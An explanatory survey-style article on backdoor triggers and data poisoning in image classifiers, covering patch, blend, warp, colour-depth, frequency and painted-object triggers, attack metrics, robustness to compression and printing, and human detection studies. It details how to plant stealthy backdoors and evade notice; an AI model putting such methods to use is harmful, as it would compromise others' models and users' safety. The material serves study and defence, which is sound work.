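# Backdoor triggers in images, sounds and scenes, and the data poisoning that makes them work

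## What a backdoor trigger is

A backdoor trigger is a signal in a machine-learning model's input, such as a small pattern in a picture or a sound in a recording, that switches on behaviour an attacker planted in the model earlier. Without the signal, the model works as its owner expects. In an early and much-cited example, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017, *BadNets*) trained a road-sign classifier that recognised ordinary stop signs about as well as an untampered one. They then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, and the model labelled the picture a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The note was the trigger, "speed limit" was the target output, and researchers call the learned link between them a backdoor, or sometimes a trojan.

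A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. This one had three: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. For each picture, it computes a probability for every class and answers with the most probable one. It learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of example inputs that developers have labeled by class. The loss measures how far the classifier's answers are from those labels, and training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the total loss.

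The loss is calculated from the labels in the file, even when they are wrong. If some pictures of stop signs with stickers are labeled "speed limit", the model lowers its loss by answering "speed limit" for those pictures. The sticker distinguishes them from all the other stop signs, so the model can easily fit them by linking the sticker to the label. Data poisoning is adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does, and each example the attacker added or altered is a poisoned example.

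### The formal definition

Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, a paper on triggers that slightly bend the picture, write the definition as a pair of equations. Let x be a clean input, y its correct label and f the trained model. Let B be the function that adds the trigger to an input, and c the function that gives the target output. A backdoored model then satisfies, for every x,

f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = c(y).

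In the most common set-up, called all-to-one, c is a constant, so every triggered input goes to the same class. In an all-to-all attack, the target output depends on the true class and is usually the next class, c(y) = y + 1, so a triggered 3 is classified as a 4. *DeBackdoor* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, also describes source-specific attacks, in which the trigger is meant to work only on inputs from one victim class. The stop-sign attack is an example, since it was meant to make the model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

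Under these equations, the trigger can be any size and doesn't have to be visual. The input can be a sound clip or a camera's view of a room, and the output can be an action. The equations describe an ideal, but real models get some clean inputs wrong and fail to respond to some triggers, so researchers report rates for both. Gu and colleagues also use a looser definition, in which a trigger is any secret property of the input that makes the backdoored model's output differ from that of an honestly trained one. This definition includes attacks that cause errors without a particular target output.

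### Planting the backdoor and using it

The attack has two steps, which may be months apart. Before or during training, the attacker plants the link between the trigger and the model's response. Once the model is in use, someone presents the trigger to it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST (2025)) that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control of both training data and test data.

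Neither step achieves much alone. Gu and colleagues found that a classifier trained without poisoned data got 90.0% of clean signs right, and still got 82.0% right when the signs had a yellow square on them. A model backdoored to mislabel any sign with the square got 1.3% of those signs right. It scored 86.4% on clean signs, and a customer with no unpoisoned model for comparison could easily miss the 3.6-point drop. The customer's own test pictures would not reveal the backdoor either, because none of them contains the trigger.

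The survey *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) compares a backdoor and its trigger to a lock and key. The model must contain the backdoor, the input must contain the trigger, and the two must match. In work the survey describes, a slight change to a trigger's appearance or position sharply weakened the attack. Nguyen and Tran deliberately trained models to require a close match. One of their models gave the target output for 99.55% of pictures bent in the chosen way, but correctly classified 93.55% of pictures bent differently.

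The trigger also distinguishes backdoors from other uses of data poisoning. In what NIST calls availability poisoning, the attacker lowers the model's accuracy on all inputs, which routine performance checks usually reveal. In targeted poisoning, the attacker makes the model fail on a few inputs chosen in advance, and those inputs need no alteration. A backdoor works on inputs the attacker has never seen, as long as someone can add the trigger to them.

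MITRE, a US non-profit, also separates planting a backdoor from using it in *ATLAS* (2020), its regularly revised public catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. The entry for use is "Insert Backdoor Trigger" (AML.T0043.004): "The adversary may add a perceptual trigger into inference data", meaning the inputs that a finished model receives. According to the entry, people may be unable to perceive the trigger, and attackers use the technique together with "Poison AI Model" (AML.T0018.000). That second entry covers planting the backdoor by any route, including editing the model's weights directly, training it on poisoned data, fine-tuning it or interfering with its training in some other way.

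A separate entry, AML.T0020, covers tampering with the data alone. MITRE now calls it "Training Data Poisoning" and lists backdoors "activated by specific inputs" among several possible results. The older wording, which linked poisoning to backdoors more directly, still appears in D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences. The *Poison Training Data* entry there describes a weakness that the attacker embeds during training and that is activated later by inputs containing an inserted trigger.

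### How a trigger differs from an adversarial example

MITRE lists "Insert Backdoor Trigger" under "Craft Adversarial Data", alongside several methods for making adversarial examples, which are easy to confuse with backdoor triggers. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model that nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. The attacker looks for a weakness left by ordinary training, typically by querying the model many times or by using its weights to calculate which pixels to change. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples as bugs in non-malicious models.

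A backdoor attacker can skip that search by picking a signal and then training the model to respond to it. Both kinds of research have used stickers on stop signs. Gu and colleagues mention earlier work in which researchers designed stickers to fool a sign classifier that had no backdoor, so the pattern depended on the model's weaknesses. With a backdoor, the pattern could be chosen freely, and a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower all worked.

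Inspecting the altered input does not always reveal which kind of attack was used. Li and colleagues point out that some adversarial perturbations are universal, meaning that one fixed pattern causes errors across many images, and in use such a pattern looks just like a trigger. The difference is how the model came to respond to it. A yellow square has no special effect on a sign classifier trained on clean data, whereas a universal perturbation can transfer from one cleanly trained model to another.

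Experiments on backdoored models support the distinction. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in an image classifier and then attacked it with ordinary adversarial perturbations designed to cause any wrong answer. The perturbations caused many errors, but the backdoor's target class was among the least frequent wrong answers. Perturbations designed to produce that class often succeeded, though possibly through mechanisms unrelated to the backdoor. A developer who finds that adversarial examples don't push a model's errors towards any one class has therefore learned little about whether the model contains a backdoor.

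Preventing adversarial examples does not necessarily prevent backdoors. Gu and colleagues expected backdoors to remain possible even if adversarial examples were eliminated, because neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and treat inputs with those properties differently. Li and colleagues cite experiments by Weng and colleagues suggesting that adversarial training, a standard defence against adversarial examples, may increase the risk from backdoors.

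### What the attacker can reach

Li and colleagues distinguish three situations by how much of the model's production the attacker controls.

At the lowest level of access, an attacker controls some of the training data, as when a developer downloads a dataset that a stranger has tampered with. The developer still chooses the model, runs the training and can clean the data first. Some of these attackers can alter examples but not their labels, which NIST treats as a separate and more realistic case, and others can change labels but not images.

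An attacker with more access runs the whole training process. This can happen when a company sends its data to an outside service to train a model. The service can change both the data and the training procedure, but the customer has specified the model's structure and would notice if it changed. The customer can also still inspect and repair the returned model.

An attacker with the most access supplies the finished weights and may not use poisoned data. In *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints*, Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues (2026) tested DFBA, an attack that plants the backdoor without any training data. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the backdoored model gave the target output for every test image with the trigger. Its accuracy on clean images was 94.3%, compared with 94.7% for a model without the backdoor. Users who can reach such a model only through an online service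 cannot repair it and can only take measures such as filtering the inputs.

An attack that needs only poisoned data also works for someone who controls the training or the weights, but an attack that needs control of training may not work through poisoned data alone. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, classifies 16 attacks, of which nine need only the data and seven need control of training. Nguyen and Tran's bent-picture attack is one of the seven. Its success rates of nearly 100% show what a malicious trainer can do, but are much weaker evidence of what somebody could do by slipping a few bent pictures into a public dataset. Tajalli and colleagues decline to rank the ten attacks they tested, partly for this reason.

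### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe how well an attack works. To see how to compute them, suppose a developer trains a road-sign classifier on 2,000 pictures, and an attacker has altered 40 of them so that the classifier labels signs bearing the trigger as "speed limit".

The **poisoning rate** is the share of the training set that is poisoned, here 40 / 2,000 = 2%. Some papers calculate it differently. Gu and colleagues added triggered copies to the training set and divided the number of copies by the size of the original set. Forty extra copies would equal 2% of the original set but 40 / 2,040, or 1.96%, of the enlarged set. The difference is trivial at low rates but grows at higher ones. An extra 1,000 copies would equal 50% of the original set but 33% of the enlarged set.

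**Clean accuracy** is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. If the model classifies 470 of 500 new trigger-free pictures correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. This figure is useful mainly when compared with the accuracy of a model without a backdoor on the same test.

The **attack success rate** is the share of triggered test inputs from outside the target class that get the target output. Suppose the target class is "speed limit" and 100 of 500 test pictures show speed-limit signs. The tester sets those aside and adds the trigger to the other 400. If the model labels 380 of them "speed limit", the attack success rate is 380 / 400 = 95%.

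The 100 real speed-limit signs are excluded because the model's correct answers on them would otherwise count as successful attacks. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) states this exclusion explicitly, but the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that runs over all test inputs. If the backdoor had failed completely, the model might still mistake 8 of the 400 other signs for speed-limit signs and classify all 100 real ones correctly. The attack success rate would then be 2% with the exclusion and 108 / 500, or 21.6%, without it.

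Even when measured carefully, the attack success rate can be above zero for a model with no backdoor. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trained models on entirely correct labels and then added a trigger to the test images. These models classified 0.1% of the triggered trucks as deer, but 6.1% of the triggered dogs as cats, because dogs and cats look alike. An attack success rate of 6% would therefore be a weak but real effect for trucks and no effect for dogs.

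Tajalli and colleagues repeated the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 with a poisoning rate of 5%. Clean accuracy was 94.5%, against 94.7% for a model trained on clean data, and the attack success rate was 100%. To evaluate defences, Wu and colleagues also measure the share of triggered inputs that get their correct label, because a defence can stop the target output and still leave the model giving another wrong answer.

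Most of the experiments use a handful of public image collections:

- MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, in grey tones and ten classes.
- CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, each only 32 by 32 pixels.
- GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, has 43 classes of road sign, with 39,209 training and 12,630 test images.
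- ImageNet is a far larger collection of photographs, whose usual version has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million training images. Many papers use a reduced version such as Tiny ImageNet, with 200 classes and 100,000 training images.

The same poisoning rate can therefore require very different amounts of work. One per cent is 500 pictures in CIFAR-10 and about 13,000 in ImageNet.

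## How a trigger is added to an image

A classifier receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so a CIFAR-10 photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is 3,072 numbers. The function B in the formal definition changes some of these numbers according to a rule, and published triggers differ mainly in that rule. A network can learn any rule that leaves a consistent trace in the poisoned examples and not in the clean ones. A person who sees a picture without the original beside it notices only changes that look out of place.

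### Patches and blended patterns

The oldest method overwrites a small block of pixels with a fixed pattern. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) describes the standard version as a black-and-white square, three pixels wide, in a corner of the picture. It covers nine of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. The attacker only has to alter training data. The same values appear in the same place in every poisoned example, so the network easily learns to link the square to the attacker's chosen label. A person who looks at the corner will usually see the square, because it isn't matched to the pixels around it.

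*Poison Ink* (2021) traces the patch's fragility to the same property, that the pattern has no relation to the picture beneath it. When software transforms the picture, the pattern changes too and stops matching what the model memorised. Developers also often crop and flip training pictures at random to add variety, and Turner and colleagues point out that this can hide a corner patch during training.

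Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, spread the pattern over the whole picture instead. Their formula is

B(x) = αk + (1 − α)x,

where x is the original image, k is a pattern of the same size and α, the blend ratio, lies between 0 and 1. Take α = 0.2, a pixel of 100 and a pattern value of 200. The new value is 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 100 = 120. Rearranging the formula gives the size of the change as α(k − x), so a pixel that already equals 200 stays put and a pixel of 250 drops to 240. Chen and colleagues also give a version that blends only inside a chosen region. With a small region and α = 1, that version overwrites pixels just as a patch does, which makes the patch and the blend two extremes of one rule.

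Blending may change each pixel only slightly, but it changes thousands of them in the same pattern in every poisoned example, and a network can combine the evidence from all of them. Whether a person notices depends on the pattern as well as on the blend ratio α. At α = 0.2, a Hello Kitty cartoon was visible over photographs of faces, like a watermark, while a pattern of random pixels was still hard to notice.

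The attacker in these experiments could add pictures to the training set but knew neither the pictures already in it nor the model. The face-recognition system under attack covered 1,283 people and had a clean accuracy of 97.83% without poisoning. After the researchers added 1,154 pictures blended with the random pattern at 0.2, the system gave the target output for 93.2% of test faces blended at the same strength, and its clean accuracy was 97.7%. They counted an answer only if the model's confidence exceeded 85%, a stricter standard than the usual definition of attack success.

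### Faint additions, stripes and reflections

Turner and colleagues made the corner patch less visible by adding it to the existing pixels. They add a fixed amount to each pixel where the pattern is white and subtract the same amount where it is black. With an amount of 16, a pixel value of 100 becomes 116 or 84. With an amount of 255, every pixel in the patch reaches the top or bottom of the range, which reproduces the original black-and-white patch. Blending reduces the picture's own contrast by pulling all pixels towards the pattern, whereas this method shifts them up or down and leaves most of the local texture in place. The network still receives the same arrangement of lightened and darkened pixels each time.

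The SIG trigger (Barni et al., 2019) adds stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave across the image. Image networks typically compare small neighbourhoods of pixels with learned templates, and evenly spaced stripes match the same template repeatedly. At low contrast, a viewer might mistake the stripes for uneven lighting or a poor scan.

ReFool, by Liu and colleagues (2020), uses a reflection as the trigger. It overlays a faint second scene, as though the photographer had been standing behind a window. This looks even more plausible than stripes because real photographs often contain such reflections. Nguyen and Tran nevertheless regard both stripes and reflections as unnatural and easy to spot, and their tests with human viewers, described in the next section, support this view.

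### Bending the picture

Nguyen and Tran's trigger, WaNet, slightly warps the existing image instead of adding anything to it. They reasoned that people are good at spotting something that doesn't belong in a picture but poor at noticing small geometric distortions.

The attacker lays a coarse grid over the picture and gives each grid point a small random shift. Smooth interpolation between the grid points then produces a shift for every pixel, and a last step keeps all the shifts within the picture's borders. The attacker generates this warping field, M, once and applies it to every picture. The altered version of a picture x is B(x) = W(x, M), where W resamples x using M.

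Suppose the field maps the new pixel in column 10 to column 10.3 of the original. If the original value is 100 in column 10 and 140 in column 11, the new value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 140 = 112. In a patch of plain sky, where both neighbours are 100, the value stays at 100. Pixel values therefore change mostly along edges, and the changes differ from picture to picture even though the shifts are always the same.

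Models trained on such pictures with ordinary poisoning had high clean accuracy and attack success, but Nguyen and Tran concluded that the models had not learned the warp. When they used a defence tool to reconstruct one model's trigger, they got a few scattered dots, which suggested that the model was relying on stray pixel-level artefacts. They then trained new models on a mixture of clean pictures, warped pictures with the target label, and pictures that were warped by a randomly altered field but kept their correct labels. This taught the models to require the close match between trigger and backdoor described earlier.

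On CIFAR-10, the resulting model had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%. Eight models, each with a different random field, had an average attack success rate of 99.40%, so the attack did not depend on one particular field. All these figures are for an attacker who controls training.

The all-to-all version did less well on some data. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs that the researchers sorted into eight classes, success fell from 99.33% with a single target class to 78.58%. That is close to the model's 78.73% accuracy on clean images, probably because the model has to recognise the true class before it can answer with the next one, so its ordinary mistakes limit the attack.

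### Coarser colours and altered frequencies

*BppAttack*, by Wang, Zhai and Ma, adds a trigger by reducing the number of colours in an image. An ordinary picture has 256 levels for each colour value. If the attacker allows only 32, evenly spaced from 0 to 255, a value of 100 moves to the nearest permitted level, about 99, and no value moves by much more than 4. Rounding can leave visible bands in smooth areas such as sky, so the attack also uses dithering, which passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. The paper cites vision research that found people are insensitive to such changes in colour depth. But a network receives the exact values, which in a triggered picture all fall on the permitted levels.

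The backdoored CIFAR-10 model had an attack success rate of 99.91% and a clean accuracy of 94.54%, compared with 94.88% for a model without a backdoor. As with WaNet, the attacker controls the data, the training and the model. The researchers needed that control because they found it hard to teach a model such small changes with the usual training method.

Other attacks change a picture's frequencies. A transform can rewrite any picture as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own strength. Low frequencies, which are the broad waves, represent smooth areas, and high frequencies represent edges and fine detail. The attacker changes the strength of a few waves and converts the result back into pixels. Since each wave extends over the whole picture, changing one wave's strength slightly alters pixels everywhere.

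In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in Frequency Domain*, Yue, Lv and colleagues set chosen frequencies in each picture to fixed target strengths. If the target is 50, a picture with a strength of 42 at that frequency gains 8 and one with 55 loses 5. The pixel pattern therefore varies between pictures, but the network can learn the trigger because the final strength is always the same. The attacker can alter training pictures but does not change their labels or control the training. The researchers report attack success above 90% on all their tasks, with a loss of about 2% in accuracy on the main task.

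They call the trigger well hidden, partly because of its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), a standard measure of how closely an altered picture matches the original. PSNR is 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE), where MSE is the mean squared change in pixel values, so a higher number means a smaller change. Their average on CIFAR-10 was 24.11 decibels, which means a typical change of about 16 on the 255-point scale. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, put most "invisible" attacks between 26 and 34 decibels, so by this measure the frequency trigger changed images more than most of those attacks do.

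### Triggers that vary by image or by target class

WaNet, BppAttack and the frequency attack each apply one rule to every picture, though the resulting pixel changes depend on the picture. Other attacks use a second neural network to design a separate trigger for each picture. Abbasi and colleagues describe an input-aware attack whose generator learns to produce triggers that work only on the pictures they were made for. Another attack, SSBA, uses steganography, which hides messages inside other data, to embed a short string of bits in each picture as a faint disturbance. The disturbance varies between pictures, but the victim model can learn to respond to the string it encodes. An attacker must control training to use the input-aware attack, but SSBA requires only poisoned data.

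Triggers can also vary by target class, so that whoever uses the backdoor can choose the output. *SFIBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the picture into separate blocks and gives each class its own combination of block and colour channel, again using only poisoned data. The design relies on faint triggers failing when they move, because otherwise the trigger for one class could activate the backdoor for another. Yin and colleagues argue mathematically that, once a faint trigger has moved to a region that doesn't overlap the old one, the model's probability for the target class falls below one half. This bound alone doesn't guarantee that the moved trigger fails when there are more than two classes. With ten, for example, a class can have a probability of 40% and still be the model's answer.

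Lin and colleagues' attack, IU, has a faint trigger for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Poisoning hundreds of pictures for every class would alter a large part of the dataset, so IU generates the triggers jointly, using a network that links similar classes. The triggers for similar classes push the victim model in related directions, so the poisoned pictures for one class also help the model learn the triggers for the others. The generator is trained to keep the PSNR of each triggered picture above a chosen level and to make a publicly available classifier assign the picture to the target class. The attacker can read and change the training pictures and labels but doesn't know the victim's model.

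With two poisoned pictures per class, or 0.16% of the training set, the attack succeeded 72.0% of the time on average, compared with 0.4% for Univ, an earlier attack with visible triggers. The gap shrank with more poisoned data, and at eight pictures per class the rates were 93.8% and 92.9%. Clean accuracy stayed at about 69.7%, the same as for an unpoisoned model. The paper's abstract reports success of "up to 91.3%" at poisoning rates as low as 0.16%, but the 72.0% average better reflects how well the attack worked at that rate.

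Some of this success may come from the patterns themselves rather than the backdoor. The generator designs them to fool an unpoisoned classifier, so they may also work as universal adversarial perturbations. Poisoning clearly contributes, since success rises with the number of poisoned pictures, but measuring how much would require testing the same patterns on an unpoisoned victim. Success also depends on the type of victim. Lin and colleagues designed the triggers using a convolutional network, which compares small neighbourhoods with templates. Against a vision transformer, which processes pictures differently, success at the 0.16% rate was 5.1%.

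### Features a picture might already contain

An attacker can also use a trigger that already appears in ordinary photographs. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers*, mention earlier attacks that used features such as racing stripes on cars. Those attackers didn't have to edit any pictures, but they could poison only those that contained the feature.

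The feature can be something other than an object. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) describes attacks that leave the training images unchanged. An automated search for a usable feature selected background colour in the CelebA photographs, and picture borders in a variant of CIFAR-10 where bordered pictures were common.

Wang, Chen and colleagues remove the limit on numbers by using image-generation software to paint a suitable object into each photograph, such as a red flower beside a dog. They call this a VSSC trigger, short for visible, semantic, sample-specific and compatible. The flower's shape, size and position vary, so the network has to learn the object rather than a fixed set of pixels. Viewers can see the flower but have little reason to question it. In a test where the attacker poisoned 5% of the data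 and had no control over training, the attack succeeded on 95.65% of test pictures from ImageNet-Dogs, a set of 20,250 photographs of 15 breeds. The model's accuracy on clean pictures was 89.20%.

A natural trigger has to suit the scenes in the dataset. The researchers found that a harness or collar made sense on animals but not on vehicles, and that red flowers looked unrealistic next to some vehicles. An everyday object can also appear in a picture by chance and set off the backdoor.

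### Why fainter triggers are less reliable

As a trigger becomes weaker, poisoned pictures look more like mislabelled clean ones. When Nguyen and Tran reduced the strength of their warp, clean accuracy hardly changed but attack success fell. They explain that the network treated the small minority of poisoned pictures as labelling errors.

When Chen and colleagues used 115 poisoned pictures and blended the random pattern at 0.2 in both training and testing, the attack succeeded 53.7% of the time. At 0.1, it succeeded 3.4% of the time. With ten times as many poisoned pictures, the rates rose to 93.2% and 44.9%, so extra data made up for some of the faintness but not all of it. The researchers also blended glasses faintly into 57 training pictures and tested with the same glasses at full strength. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time with medium-sized purple sunglasses and 7.25% of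 the time with large black-framed reading glasses. The researchers suggest that the sunglasses were easier to learn because they cover more of the face.

Lin and colleagues found the same trade-off with IU, which succeeded less often as they required a higher PSNR. Their results also show that how faint a trigger appears to be depends on the measure. At the two lowest PSNR settings, IU's triggers scored better than the visible Univ triggers on PSNR but worse on two other standard measures of visual similarity.

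A trigger that the model has learned works only if it survives later processing of the image. JPEG compression saves space largely by discarding fine detail that people barely notice, and many faint triggers depend on that detail. In *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, Li, Chen and Chen (2026) found that stronger compression sharply reduced the success of such triggers, as did filtering the high frequencies out of test images. Storing a poisoned dataset as JPEG files may also remove the trigger before training starts, so experiments that feed poisoned pixels straight into training can overstate the danger. The same researchers show that attackers can design triggers with compression in mind, so it isn't a dependable defence.

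Small patches and faint whole-image patterns tend to fail under different kinds of image changes. According to *M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (2022), triggers confined to a small part of the picture are sensitive to rotation, cropping and resizing, which change their position and appearance. The paper's own trigger, a subtle disturbance, withstood rotation and cropping better than a rival that altered small areas of pixels, but heavy JPEG compression weakened it more. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* also found that geometric and similar transformations weakened patches, while compression defeated sinusoidal stripes.

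Wang, Chen and colleagues ran a harsher test in which they printed pictures containing the trigger and photographed the prints. The table gives their results on ImageNet-Dogs with 5% of the training data poisoned. The clean accuracy figures are for the original digital files.

| Trigger | Clean accuracy | Attack success, digital files | Attack success, photographed prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 86.9% | 99.6% | 0.0% |
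| Blended pattern | 88.1% | 97.3% | 26.2% |
| Sinusoidal stripes (SIG) | 87.6% | 83.6% | 9.5% |
| Hidden string (SSBA) | 89.1% | 99.4% | 0.0% |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | 71.7% | 91.3% | 9.5% |
| Smooth warp (WaNet) | 66.5% | 99.6% | 76.2% |
| Painted-in flower (VSSC) | 89.2% | 95.7% | 97.6% |

The patch failed completely, although it is the most conspicuous artificial trigger in the table. A visible trigger can still fail if the model has learned to rely on exact pixel values. The flower still worked, probably because it was large and the model had already been trained on many forms of it.

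These numbers warrant some caution because the researchers were testing rivals to their own attack, and the percentages for the photographed prints are consistent with a test of only 42 pictures. WaNet's 76.2% success rate is less impressive than it looks because the model classified only 33.3% of the clean prints correctly. Nguyen and Tran had reported 96% success when they photographed 50 triggered pictures on a screen. The gap suggests that WaNet's reliability depends heavily on the dataset and the conditions. Even on digital files, it succeeded on only 34.9% of images in a second dataset, which consisted of food pictures.

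Abbasi and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that hiding a trigger better often makes it more fragile. They recommend that researchers report both how visible a trigger is and how well it survives realistic processing. The next table lists what each family changes, the access its published attacks assumed, and its main weakness.

| Family | What changes | Access assumed | Main weakness |
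|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | A small block of pixels takes fixed values | Training data | Easy to see; fails when its position or appearance changes |
| Blended pattern | Every pixel moves part of the way towards a pattern | Training data | Hard to learn at low strength |
| Faint added pattern | Chosen pixels become slightly lighter or darker | Training data | Low contrast makes it easier to lose in compression |
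| Sinusoidal stripes | Brightness rises and falls across the picture | Training data | Compression removes them |
| Fake reflection | A faint second scene appears | Training data | Attentive viewers can spot it |
| Smooth warp (WaNet) | Parts of the picture shift slightly | Control of training | Hard to learn when weak; uneven results across datasets |
| Reduced colour depth (BppAttack) | Colour values move to fewer levels | Control of data, training and model | Hard to teach by ordinary training |
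| Frequency change | A few wave patterns gain or lose strength | Training data | Stronger changes are easier to learn but easier to see |
| Image-specific trigger | Each picture gets its own disturbance | Training data (SSBA) or control of training (input-aware) | Fails after printing and photographing |
| Class-specific trigger (SFIBA, IU) | Each target class has its own faint pattern | Training data; IU also uses a public classifier | SFIBA's triggers depend on position; IU's transfer poorly to some types of model |
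| Natural feature | The picture contains a plausible object or attribute | Training data | Must suit the scene; can appear by chance |

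## Whether people notice the trigger

Researchers often call a trigger imperceptible without testing whether people notice it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and Seek*, noted that papers on attacks against image classifiers rarely tested such claims, and that very few used human viewers. Many papers instead report a number that compares the altered picture with the original. Such numbers are a fair guide to whether a person would see a difference with both pictures side by side, but a much poorer guide to whether the altered picture would look odd by itself, which is usually the more realistic test.

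### What the similarity measures calculate

The simplest measures are distances between pixel values. One counts the pixels that changed, another adds up the changes and a third takes the largest single change. PSNR depends on the mean squared change. None of these depends on where the changes are. Adding 10 to every pixel gives a mean squared change of 100 and a PSNR of 28.1 decibels, and changing one pixel in a hundred by 100 gives the same figures. The first picture looks slightly brighter, while the second may have a conspicuous square in the corner.

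SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the two pictures one small window at a time. For a window x in the original and the same window y in the altered picture, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + c₁)(2σₓᵧ + c₂) / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + c₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + c₂)].

Here μ is the window's average brightness, σ² is its variance (a measure of contrast), and σₓᵧ measures whether pixel brightness in the two windows rises and falls together. The small constants c₁ and c₂ keep the result stable in dark or flat areas. The score is 1 when the windows are identical.

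A uniform change in brightness barely affects SSIM. If the average pixel value rises from 100 to 110 and the pattern stays the same, the score is still above 0.99. But a small movement can lower it a great deal. Suppose a window contains stripes one pixel wide, with alternating values of 50 and 150, and the pattern moves sideways by one pixel. This swaps the light and dark pixels, so the score falls almost to −1, the lowest possible, although a viewer would see the same stripes. A subtle warp moves pixels less than this, but it lowers the score for the same reason.

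LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs two pictures through a trained neural network and measures how far apart the network's internal responses are. Identical pictures score 0. LPIPS usually matches human judgement better than pixel distances do, but it can still give a visible trigger and a subtle one similar scores.

Tajalli and colleagues found that a BadNets patch and a WaNet warp scored about the same on measures of image similarity on Tiny ImageNet. The patch and the warp had PSNRs of 26.5 and 26.6 decibels and LPIPS scores of 0.042 and 0.040, and the patch did slightly better on SSIM, at 0.96 against 0.93. But people noticed the patch more often in Nguyen and Tran's test with road signs, where viewers identified 91% of the patched pictures and 61% of the warped ones.

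The measures are even more misleading when a trigger shifts the colours. One trigger Liu and colleagues tested was an Instagram filter, which changes the colours of the whole photograph. Its average PSNR was 12.6 decibels, the worst of any attack in the study, but viewers who didn't have the original called only 33% to 39% of the filtered pictures suspicious. A square pattern scored better, at 19.0 decibels, but viewers flagged it about 99% of the time. SSIM is similarly misleading for moving images. *Sneaky Spikes* (2023) studied recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of full pictures. It found similar SSIM scores for an obvious stationary trigger and one that left the recording looking no different from the clean version.

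These examples cast doubt on any fixed threshold for invisibility. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* describes triggers with LPIPS scores up to 0.29 as well within the limit for imperceptibility. Every attack Liu and colleagues tested would have passed, since the highest average score in their study was 0.122. That score was for a watermark that viewers noticed 98.7% of the time when they saw it beside the original. Scores depend somewhat on image size and on the network used to compute them, but those differences are unlikely to justify such a loose limit.

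Lin and colleagues call their triggers visually imperceptible at PSNRs of 26 to 34 decibels. Three backdoor attacks in Liu and colleagues' study that also spread faint noise over the picture had average PSNRs of 27 to 35 decibels, and viewers noticed them 70% to 80% of the time. Viewers may notice Lin and colleagues' triggers less often, because they used ImageNet photographs, whose busy content hides noise better than most of the pictures in Liu and colleagues' study, but the PSNR alone isn't enough to tell.

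### What viewers noticed

Nguyen and Tran selected 25 road-sign pictures, made triggered copies with each of five methods, and mixed each set of copies with the originals. For each method, they explained how the trigger worked to 40 people, who then judged whether each of the 50 pictures was genuine. The fooling rate was the share of wrong answers, including clean pictures mistaken for altered ones, so guessing would give 50%. The rate was 28.0% for warping, 7.7% for reflections, 7.4% for patches, 5.7% for blended patterns and 2.6% for stripes.

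The warp was much harder to spot than the older triggers, but the paper overstates this by calling it imperceptible to "even sharp-eyed people". Viewers identified 61.4% of the warped signs and wrongly flagged only 17.4% of the clean ones. Two of the warped signs they identified most often were a circular sign that wasn't quite round and a sign with a slightly curved edge. Road signs are probably a hard test for a warping trigger because their shapes are simple and standard.

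Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with 40 briefed people and 20 pictures per method, half of them containing the trigger. The fooling rate was 35.4% for warping, 34.3% for the hidden strings of SSBA, 21.4% for reduced colour depth, and below 2% for blended patterns and stripes. Tajalli and colleagues found that the colour-depth trigger had the highest PSNR of ten attacks on all four datasets, at about 40.5 decibels, yet Wang and colleagues' viewers identified 86% of the pictures that contained it. The two studies may have used the trigger at different strengths. The viewers also flagged 29% of the clean pictures, perhaps because people told to look for coarse colours start to find them in ordinary photographs.

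Wang and colleagues' own trigger, an object painted into the scene, had a fooling rate of 51.3%, about what guessing would give. But the viewers had a different task here, which was to tell pictures with a painted-in harness from photographs that already contained a real one. The result shows that the painting was convincing, but the harness itself was in plain view.

Liu and colleagues ran the largest study, testing 10 backdoor attacks and 10 adversarial example attacks on six image datasets. They collected 1,526 questionnaire responses, containing 30,369 judgements, from computer science students. One group saw each altered picture beside its original and said whether the two looked identical. A second group saw three clean pictures from the same dataset and then judged 20 others one by one. A third group judged pictures without any reference pictures.

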